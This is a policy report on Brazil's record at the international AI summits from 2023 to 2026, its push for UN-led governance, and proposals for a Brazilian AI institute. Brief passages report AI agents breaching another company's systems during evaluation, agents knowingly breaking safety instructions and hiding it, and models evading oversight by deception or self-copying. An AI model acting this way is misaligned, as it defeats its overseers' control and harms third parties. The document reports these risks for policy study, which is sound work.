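# Brazil at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits, 2023 to 2025

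## What Brazil signed, and where it was absent

Brazil signed the joint texts of the international artificial intelligence summits at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and in Paris in February 2025. It is missing from the official record of the Seoul summit, held between the two. Neither the British nor the Japanese list of governments at Seoul includes Brazil, and Brazil is not among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement there with the European Union.

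The summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss. In *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, a paper for the Brazilian digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta (2025) likens the summits to a "diplomatic fair" in which hosts have wide freedom over the event and states bargain over who will hold the next one. The summits produce political statements that no parliament ratifies and no body enforces, and a government that signs one has no duty to attend the following summit. No central office records who attended or signed, so Brazil's record has to come from the press releases and lists of the host and participating governments.

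Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines it more fully as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks at or above the level of "today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition has no fixed technical threshold, so the models it covers change as the technology improves.

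An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It usually has no regulatory powers. Britain launched its own at the Bletchley summit. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, counts eight such institutions created between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries among them.

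By signing the declaration in 2023, Brazil went on record as accepting that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The declaration's best-known passage describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The signatories were concerned that people could misuse the models on purpose, and that the models could escape control because they do not act as humans intend. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They considered the matter urgent partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

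The signatories also wanted AI to serve health, education, food security and biodiversity, and to help achieve the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. The declaration names the United Nations only in connection with those goals. The signatories mentioned bridging the digital divide and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They recognised everyday concerns, including bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, in areas where AI is already in use, such as housing, employment and justice.

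The signatories agreed that many AI risks are international by nature and that countries should address them together. They proposed to do so through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future summits, and gave no single forum the lead. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

Signing committed Brazil to little that anyone could measure. The governments resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks and set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of them and developing national policies in response, including evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and more public-sector expertise. They promised to support an international scientific research network on frontier AI safety and to sustain a global dialogue, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The text sets no budget, deadline or duty to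 report, and phrases such as "as appropriate" soften several of the promises. The signatories placed a particularly strong responsibility on developers of frontier AI. They expected developers to test their systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

Cuéllar's influential account of the summit, *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), credits Brazil with a further commitment. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that Britain had persuaded China and major developing countries, including Brazil, to sign a joint commitment on testing models before their release, and that 28 governments backed it.

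The British record does not support this. The testing plan was a separate document from a smaller meeting on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Brazil is not on the list, nor are China, India or Indonesia. The UK government's summary of the whole summit also attributes the agreement on testing only to "a number of countries" and the companies. Cuéllar chaired one of the summit's roundtables, but the host government's list is better evidence than a commentary written a week later. Twenty-eight countries agreed the declaration, so the commentary may conflate the two documents.

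The testing plan, to which Brazil was not a party, went further than the declaration. Its participants recognised a growing role for governments in ensuring that outside evaluators examine frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards shared methods and, where safe, share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. They also hoped to help developing countries build their own testing capacity, an aim that could have covered Brazil as a later partner.

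Brazil did join a different agreement on the second day, when all the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as the chair announced in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023). Brazil's science ministry then invited André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, to serve as the country's expert, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025).

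It is unclear who represented Brazil at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Brazil among the governments confirmed to attend but names no delegates for any country, and no readily available source in English or Portuguese identifies Brazil's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which covers the first day's eight roundtables, lists ministers from Canada and Singapore among the chairs but nobody from Brazil. In the companion *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) for 2 November, the chairs are all British ministers. On both days the chairs summarised the discussions without attributing points to particular countries, so their summaries do not show whether Brazil spoke at any of the roundtables.

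### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release that announced the Bletchley Declaration, describes it as a "mini virtual summit", with the next full in-person meeting to follow in France. Ministers ultimately met in person in Seoul, and the summit produced two texts backed by quite different groups of countries.

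At the leaders' session on 21 May, ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The same group had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. Brazil did not adopt the declaration, but neither did 17 other countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence is little evidence of anything particular to Brazil.

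The Seoul Ministerial Statement, from the following day, is more telling because 27 countries and the European Union signed it. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. The main examples in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* are models that could meaningfully help non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Governments were to work out proposals with companies, researchers and civil society in time for the Paris summit. The ministers also discussed access to AI resources for small firms and universities, and the use of AI against problems such as climate change and food insecurity.

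Brazil's absence from this statement stands out in a comparison of three lists: the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, the governments that the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists as participants in Seoul, and the signatories of the ministerial statement. The table groups countries that appear on the same lists. It omits the European Union, which agreed to both texts and whose Commission is on the participants list.

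| Countries | Bletchley Declaration | On British list for Seoul | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes |
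| New Zealand | Joined in October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | No |

Brazil, China and Ireland were the only three of the 28 Bletchley countries that did not sign in Seoul. The UK government noted at the time that China sent representatives and took part in the ministers' discussions. Ireland belongs to the European Union, which signed in its own right, although other member states such as France and Spain also signed individually. These records show no comparable link between Brazil and the summit.

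A Japanese document supports the British one. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), an account of the ministers' sessions from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as "Main participants", and Brazil is not among them. Other governments may also have attended, since the list covers only the main participants, and it omits Italy, which is on the British list. The two governments' lists of signatories match completely, so the evidence that Brazil did not sign is stronger than the evidence that no Brazilian official was present.

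Brazil's absence from the British list of participants does not by itself explain why it did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, since countries could evidently join a summit text without being on the published list. Eight countries did so at Seoul, among them Chile, Mexico, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The British government last updated that list on 13 June, three weeks after the summit. Something similar had happened at Bletchley, where Chile is among the countries behind the declaration but is not on the list of attendees that Britain issued the day before the summit. New Zealand, which was on the Bletchley list, joined the declaration almost a year later.

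The British and Japanese documents do not explain Brazil's absence. They are equally consistent with Brazil not being invited, declining an invitation, objecting to the text, or failing to approve it in time. Without an explanation from the Brazilian or Korean government, the reason remains unclear.

### Paris, February 2025

Brazil's presence at the third summit is much better documented. Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to a note from Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (Itamaraty) that O Mundo Diplomático republished. Vieira spoke on a panel about effective and inclusive governance, where he argued for a role for institutions such as the United Nations. He then met the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and they discussed relations between the two countries, European, Latin American and global affairs, and the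 technological questions on the summit's agenda.

The summit ended on 11 February with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. About sixty countries and organisations signed it, roughly twice as many as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil signed, as did China and Ireland, the two other Bletchley countries that had not signed in Seoul.

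As the title suggests, the emphasis had shifted. The signatories' priorities included widening access to AI to reduce digital divides, creating conditions for innovation that avoid concentrating the market in a few companies, and improving outcomes for workers. They also addressed AI's energy use and welcomed plans for an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track it. They wanted closer international coordination of AI governance.

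Safety has a smaller place in the Paris statement. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. But the statement has no counterpart to the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm, and it does not set the thresholds for severe risk that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss in Paris. By signing it, Brazil withdrew nothing it had accepted in 2023 but took on nothing new concerning extreme risks.

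The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, which Brazil supported. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Washington gave no detailed explanation. In a speech on the summit's final day, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could damage the industry. Britain had started the summits and helped to organise the one in Seoul nine months earlier, where Brazil's name was missing from the text.

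| Summit | Brazil's representative | Text | Did Brazil sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Government listed; delegate not publicly identified | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None listed | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None listed | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mauro Vieira, foreign minister | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes |

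## Brazil's case for governance through the United Nations

By the time Vieira spoke in Paris, the Brazilian government had spent eight months arguing for international AI rules made by all states. In its view, a few companies in even fewer countries control the leading AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, and rules written by those companies and their home governments would tend to serve their interests. Legitimate rules therefore need a forum where every state has a seat, and the United Nations is the obvious candidate because its membership is universal. Brazil also argued that the rules must cover access to computing power, data and skills, since a country that lacks all three gains little from an agreement that covers only the dangers of other countries' models.

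President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Brazil's diplomats made this case piece by piece between June 2024 and September 2025, and no single Brazilian speech lays it out quite this way. They mostly implied, rather than stated, that when power is concentrated, the rules serve those who hold it.

### From the G7 to the United Nations

Lula made the core of the argument on 14 June 2024, as a guest at the G7 summit in Italy. Verdélio, reporting for the public news agency Agência Brasil, quoted him as saying that the digital world was concentrated to an unprecedented degree in the hands of a few people and companies, and that AI made the imbalance worse. Lula also said that existing institutions of governance "perpetuate privileges", which was the closest he came in the speech to explaining why they could not keep making the rules. He proposed intergovernmental governance of AI "in which all States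 have a seat", in the English version that The Brazilian Report (2024) published. He did not say which institution should host it.

In the text of the speech that Congresso em Foco published, Lula asked for AI that is "safe, transparent and emancipatory", respects human rights and protects personal data. He wanted it to strengthen cultural and linguistic diversity and the digital economies of the Global South, and to be a tool for peace and not for war. The passage does not mention the danger of models escaping human control, which Brazil had acknowledged at Bletchley seven months before.

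Brazil chaired the G20, a group of major economies, in the same year. According to *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026), Lula's government made digital inclusion and AI governance central to the agenda and pressed for developing countries to have a meaningful say. As chair, Brazil could set the agenda, which it had been unable to do as a guest of the G7. But the G20's membership is also selective, so Brazil could use it to promote governance through the UN but not as a substitute for the UN.

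In Paris, Vieira presented concentrated control of AI as a danger to democracy as well as to economic fairness. Itamaraty, Brazil's foreign ministry, quoted two sentences of the speech in its notice that day. In one, Vieira warned of serious consequences for democratic systems if the AI revolution stayed "without controls in the hands of a few actors". In the other, Vieira called for an inclusive process with "adequate representation of developing countries". This is a softer demand than a seat for every state, and reformed summits could conceivably meet it.

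The firmest text came from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that Brazil chaired in 2025. In a concept note before the leaders' meeting, Brazil argued that a few companies or countries should not control the development of AI (Patrick, *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*). The leaders adopted a declaration on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July. They wanted the United Nations to lead global governance, and they backed open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). They also sought fair access for all countries, whatever their level of economic development, according to the official account (D’Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

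Brazil could now present its view as a joint one, supported by China, India and Russia. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa of Data Privacy Brasil, also treated the declaration as a common position of Global South countries, comparing it with a text on the same subject from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

Two months later, in a speech to a virtual BRICS summit on 8 September, Lula connected the demand to a much older Brazilian one, for new members of the UN Security Council from Latin America, Africa and Asia. He then described digital matters as another central gap in the multilateral system (Lula, 2025, *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS*). He said that without democratic governance, a few companies from a few countries would go on dominating, and countries without digital sovereignty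 would be open to foreign manipulation. He added that he was not calling for technological isolation.

Brazil made its full case at the United Nations on 25 September 2025, at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all governments. Norberto Moretti, Brazil's deputy permanent representative, said that BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the core of AI governance, and called this "a belief now made reality through the Global Dialogue". The statement, which the Ministério das Relações Exteriores published in full, goes further on practical matters than the earlier speeches. Moretti asked for voluntary financing to build capacity in developing countries, warned against "new forms of structural dependency", and invited every UN member to endorse the BRICS declaration.

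Brazil has made a much more detailed case for who should govern AI than for what they should decide. Moretti's statement does not specify what the UN should be able to require of a company or a government, who would test the most capable models, or what would happen if a test went badly.

### The Brazilian AI plan

The government has tried to give Brazilians some of the access it asks for internationally. In July 2024, the month after the G7 speech, it presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, with about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. The plan's aims include a national supercomputer, language models in Portuguese, training for workers and researchers, and wider use of AI in public services and business.

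The government put more emphasis on technological independence in 2026. On 20 August, while visiting a science park near Natal, Lula announced a supercomputer for the state of Rio Grande do Norte and a new phase of Brazil's AI plan, according to *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. Brasil de Fato's *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial* (2026) described the plan as a set of measures to expand the country's capacity to develop and use AI, with a focus on technological sovereignty. In October, after winning re-election, Lula said Brazil would develop its own AI to avoid depending on China or the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Бразилия разработает свой ИИ, заявил Лула да Силва* (2026).

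Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign-policy adviser, told a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026 that AI had two poles, the United States and China, and that neither Latin America nor Europe was leading. According to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026), Brazil's response was to side with neither country and draw capital and technology from both.

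Brazil is already a large customer of the companies whose power Lula criticises. Dias cites a 2025 study that put public spending on Google products at more than $200 million over three and a half years. After speaking at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and described the government's plan to attract investment in data centres. Brazil can buy from Google and still want the UN to set rules for it, but buying from Google does mean that a data centre in Brazil may add computing capacity without giving the country much more control.

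### Who gets a seat

Multilateral governance means rule-making by states, and in Brazil's usage every state participates. In multistakeholder governance, companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside states. The usual example is the internet's system of names and addresses, and Brazilians who distrust the multistakeholder model often begin their criticism with it.

James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, argued against the shared governance model used by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, in *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, an opinion piece CircleID published the week after the New Delhi summit. ICANN promised shared governance, but in Görgen's account large American technology companies gained the control that the US government gave up, and civil society was left with a token role. He expects a worse outcome with AI because large models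 cost so much to develop that a participant without billions of dollars in computing power, data and talent cannot take part as an equal. States are unequal too, but in a multilateral body they are at least formally equal and can negotiate binding obligations.

That argument is strong against giving companies a share in decisions but weaker against letting them and other groups be heard, and the government does not want to exclude them. Moretti asked the UN for broad participation by people from developing countries "from all concerning sectors of society". At the G7 summit of June 2026 in Évian, France, Lula called the engagement of large technology companies "indispensable" to a safe and ethical digital future, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). In the same speech, he said that regulating the digital environment was central to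 protecting fundamental rights. The official position is therefore closer to consulting everyone and having states decide than to a purely diplomatic process.

Brazilian organisations outside government share much of the government's concern about corporate power, but they want to take part in their own right. Before the Paris summit, six members of a Brazilian digital-rights coalition drew up a joint list of priorities, which ARTIGO 19 (2025) presented at an event on 29 January. The list included global action on the economic power of large technology companies. Data Privacy Brasil, one of the six, later announced that it would attend the first meeting of the UN Dialogue with its own priorities and another set agreed with a Global South alliance.

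The think tank CEBRI leans further towards the multistakeholder model. CEBRI's *The São Paulo Charter on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) came out of a seminar in August 2025 and combines the views of government, universities, civil society and business. It proposes guidelines for "responsible, inclusive, and innovation-driven" governance in Brazil and Latin America. Private companies helped to shape it, a practice that Görgen thinks ends in corporate capture.

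### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, and Lula attended in person. On 19 February he acknowledged two other initiatives: China's proposal for an international AI cooperation organisation focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7. "But none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", he said, according to the news agency ANBA. He also objected that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value or income to the countries the data came from. The Brazilian presidency headlined *Mission to India* (2026) with another of his lines, that when few control the algorithms, "it is not innovation, but domination".

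Brazil then endorsed a declaration that omits the central demand of Lula's speech. The full text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains neither "United Nations" nor any form of "multilateral", whereas even the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned the UN in passing. The 2026 text also does not mention developing countries or the Global South. "Multistakeholder" appears twice, each time beside "international cooperation".

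Brazil did better on access to AI. The endorsing governments recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and available so that all countries could develop and use AI. They took note of a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers. They also promised to respect national sovereignty. But the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short document, and the governments committed no money to any of these initiatives.

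Dias concluded that the agenda Lula came to defend had lost "where it mattered most", and the declaration's wording supports that conclusion. Brazil's endorsement is weaker evidence that it changed its mind. Eighty-seven countries backed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They included China, India and Russia, which had joined Brazil in the BRICS call for UN leadership seven months earlier, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris. A text that all these governments could accept was unlikely to settle which institution should be in charge.

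Görgen stated in CircleID that Lula was reluctant to support the text because it lacked references to multilateralism and the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it at the last minute. Görgen introduced this with "It is known that" and named no source. Dias repeated the claim but relied on Görgen for it, so it remains unconfirmed.

Brazil's case faced another difficulty because it relies on developing countries acting together, and India, one of the largest, preferred a small group that could offer preferential access to advanced chips. During Lula's visit, Brazil and India signed a digital partnership covering digital public infrastructure and AI development, including discussions on large language models. On 20 February India also became the twelfth member of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the supply chains for AI and semiconductors, which Brazil has not joined. Rafael Zanatta, director of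 Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that India's industrial policy had become closely aligned with what the United States wanted.

### The UN process and the case for smaller summits

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, neither of which writes binding rules. The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss cooperation and share practices (United Nations, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions, who assess evidence for governments.

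The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, economics, security, human rights and governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's main warning to governments was that good policy needs scientific evidence, but they may miss their chance to act if they wait for conclusive findings.

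The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
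- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to convene.

That list includes much of Brazil's own argument. But the co-chairs described the UN as a convener, a smaller role than the leadership BRICS had asked for. They also endorsed multistakeholder engagement, a phrase critics disliked in New Delhi.

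Supporters of small summits can argue that they act faster. Governments promised a dialogue in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, but it did not meet until July 2026. The smaller group at Bletchley agreed its testing plan within a two-day meeting. Small groups can also include the companies that build the models, whose cooperation outside testers need. They can discuss technical dangers in detail, whereas a body of more than 190 states has to find language that nearly all of them will accept. The four areas of agreement in Geneva do not include catastrophic risk or loss of control.

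Brazil's reply is mainly about legitimacy. In New Delhi, Lula objected that the alternatives lack universality, and Moretti valued the Dialogue as a platform of "much-needed legitimacy and cooperation". This addresses whose rules other countries should accept, but not the complaint about speed. A country could reasonably want a small group to test dangerous models now while the UN works on rules for everyone.

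The record supports Brazil more strongly on the question of dilution. The summits lost their focus on extreme risk as they grew, and the New Delhi text says only that understanding "potential security aspects" of AI remains important. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed extreme risk directly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, released on 21 September 2026. It announced the panel's assessment of an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. It warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, and that stopping this incident gave no assurance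 that more capable agents could be controlled.

A panel of scientists can be blunt partly because it does not have to negotiate with governments. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, sees that independence as fragile. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take political realities into account. The panel will lose authority if it lacks that freedom or ignores those realities.

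Brazil has continued to sign voluntary texts while it waits for stronger ones. On 16 November 2026, at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, it joined an international commitment on the sustainable development of AI, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* (2026). The Global Dialogue's second meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

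## Brazil and the network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration also agreed on a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. According to CEBRI's summary, they wanted joint research and common safety protocols. Their agreement prepared the ground for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco that November. Brazil was not one of them and was still not a member in July 2026.

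The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Kenya signed the ministers' statement the next day, as did Chile, India, Mexico and other countries that did not join the network.

### What the network does

The network's members compare ways of testing advanced AI models and try to agree on good practice. They do not license models or make rules for companies. In December 2025 they met researchers and companies in San Diego, and Britain's AI Security Institute later published the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state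 how uncertain the results are.

They also agreed that evaluators need to choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use. Finding the best performance requires "elicitation", in which testers vary the prompts and settings to draw out what a model can do, because a dangerous model may otherwise look incapable.

Members also agree that tests should cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This point matters more to Brazil because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Portuguese, and institutes that test mainly in English could miss this.

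At the San Diego meeting, the network also took a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The change reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, elicitation, record-keeping and ways to make results comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes the French institute's advice to evaluators with few resources, which is to work out which decision a test could change, then start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.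 At that point, AISI listed the same ten members as at the network's founding.

### Brazil outside the network

Brazil had no AI safety institute in 2025, according to CEBRI, but that alone does not explain its absence from the network. Australia, France and Kenya became founding members in November 2024, although a table from the previous month, which CEBRI reproduced from an American think tank, names no institute for any of them. India, by contrast, is not a member, even though Zanatta describes an Indian institute that coordinates the work of companies, universities and civil society groups under the supervision of the electronics ministry.

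By late 2026 Brazil's national AI plan included a related body, the National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, to help make AI systems used in Brazil easier to explain, audit and supervise. In August 2026 Lula announced a "structure focused on algorithmic transparency", according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). It is unclear whether this is the planned centre or whether it has started work. Auditing the systems that Brazilians use is different from testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, although the two need some of the same skills.

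No readily available statement from the Brazilian government explains why Brazil is outside the network or whether it would like to join, so its stance can only be inferred from its conduct. That conduct does not suggest a general objection to bodies smaller than the UN. In July 2026 Brazil became one of the 29 founding countries of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO voltada à cooperação* (2026). Lula had earlier said in New Delhi that this Chinese initiative could not replace the UN. Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, reported that Itamaraty presented WAICO as supporting beneficial, safe, ethical and human-centred uses of AI.

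### An institute for safety and opportunities

The most detailed proposal for a Brazilian institute comes from outside government. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, wrote *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025) with CEBRI's support. Microsoft, which has a direct interest in how governments oversee AI, partly funded the paper. Microsoft is also a corporate member of CEBRI, as are Amazon Web Services, Google and Huawei.

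ITS Rio and CEBRI argue that the first safety institutes focused too heavily on risk, and sometimes treated safety as only a matter of threats to human existence. They want a Brazilian institute to give as much attention to helping the country use and develop AI as it gives to risk. The institute would do research, publish technical guidelines, bring together people working on AI in different sectors, and advise regulators and companies, but it would have no power to regulate.

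Independence is central to the design. The organisations concluded from the Paris summit that a body under the control of a single actor can change direction quickly. The American institute was under review at the time, after President Trump's administration repealed the previous government's order on AI risks. They offer two ways to reduce this danger in Brazil:

- An independent centre, in which government, business, researchers and civil society share control. No group could easily take it over, but officials would find it harder to participate formally.
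- A government body that works closely with the other groups. Officials could participate fully, but it would be difficult to fund from outside the state.

Whether the institute is independent or part of the government would affect Brazil's relations with the network. ITS Rio and CEBRI note that governments run all the existing institutes. An independent centre might therefore struggle to represent Brazil among them, even though the proposal calls for the institute to work with the network. A government body would fit in more easily but would have less of the independence that the organisations want.

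To save money, the institute would mostly adapt tests and standards that others have developed. It would also act as a "hub of hubs", connecting Brazilian research bodies with each other and with institutes abroad. ITS Rio and CEBRI want Brazil to contribute its own methods to this exchange and influence the international agenda.

The organisations discussed the idea with more than 40 researchers from technology centres during the Paris summit. A month later they consulted more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations. Participants warned against isolating Brazil from the existing institutes, and their views on safety were closer to those of the first institutes than the paper's were. The summary of the consultations recommends keeping to safety and risk, in the form of "AI red lines", or uses of AI that should be off limits, such as mass surveillance and social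 scoring.

Britain is a weak example in ITS Rio and CEBRI's case for a "second wave" of institutes. They present the removal of "safety" from the British institute's name in 2025 as a move towards economic opportunity, but elsewhere in the same paper they explain that the new name, the AI Security Institute, signalled a sharper focus on criminal and hostile uses of AI. France and India are better examples of the shift they describe.

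### Safety for data workers and elections

Data Privacy Brasil wants to change what safety means. In his briefing for the organisation, Zanatta builds on work by the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi. The centre's researchers object that the Bletchley summit's approach, once it dominates global governance, pushes aside harms that have already happened, especially in the Global South, where governments and companies often use AI amid deep inequality and weak public institutions. They do not deny that frontier models could also cause catastrophic harm.

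The alternative is sociotechnical safety, which covers everyday harms as well as extreme events. Its supporters would call an algorithm unsafe if it discriminated against people, excluded them from public services or placed them under excessive surveillance. In their view, institutions and society produce safety, so a model that is safe in one country may be unsafe in another with weaker regulators. They also want affected communities to help decide which risks matter, instead of leaving that to technologically powerful states and large developers.

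Data Privacy Brasil added two arguments of its own at a meeting in Delhi in November 2025. One concerned the people who label training data and moderate content, who often work for contractors in insecure jobs and repeatedly see violent or sexually explicit material without adequate psychological support. Zanatta argues that nobody can call an AI system safe if making it depends on exploiting these workers.

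The other concerned elections. Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, a research organisation, run an observatory of AI in Brazilian elections. Drawing on its evidence, Zanatta argues that the danger goes beyond individual false posts, because generative AI, recommendation systems and automated promotion of synthetic content can flood public debate until voters find it hard to deliberate or to trust the result. He wants audits of the systems that control large flows of information, and limits on the mass production and spread of disinformation.

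### Bill 2338/2023 and Inmetro

Another approach relies on regulation and on institutions that Brazil already has. *Takeaways from the São Paulo Seminar on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Pita Costa, Crnko and colleagues, 2025) sets out the São Paulo Charter in full. The charter would leave regulators in finance, health, education and transport to deal with AI in their own fields. The data protection agency, ANPD, would contribute technical expertise, and a national council would advise and look for gaps. For international work, the charter directs Brazil to the OECD, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It does not mention safety institutes or the network, even though CEBRI helped organise the seminar behind it.

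Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. It would create a National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). A designated authority would audit AI systems, punish companies that broke the rules, issue guidelines and coordinate with other agencies. The SIA would have enforcement powers that safety institutes usually lack.

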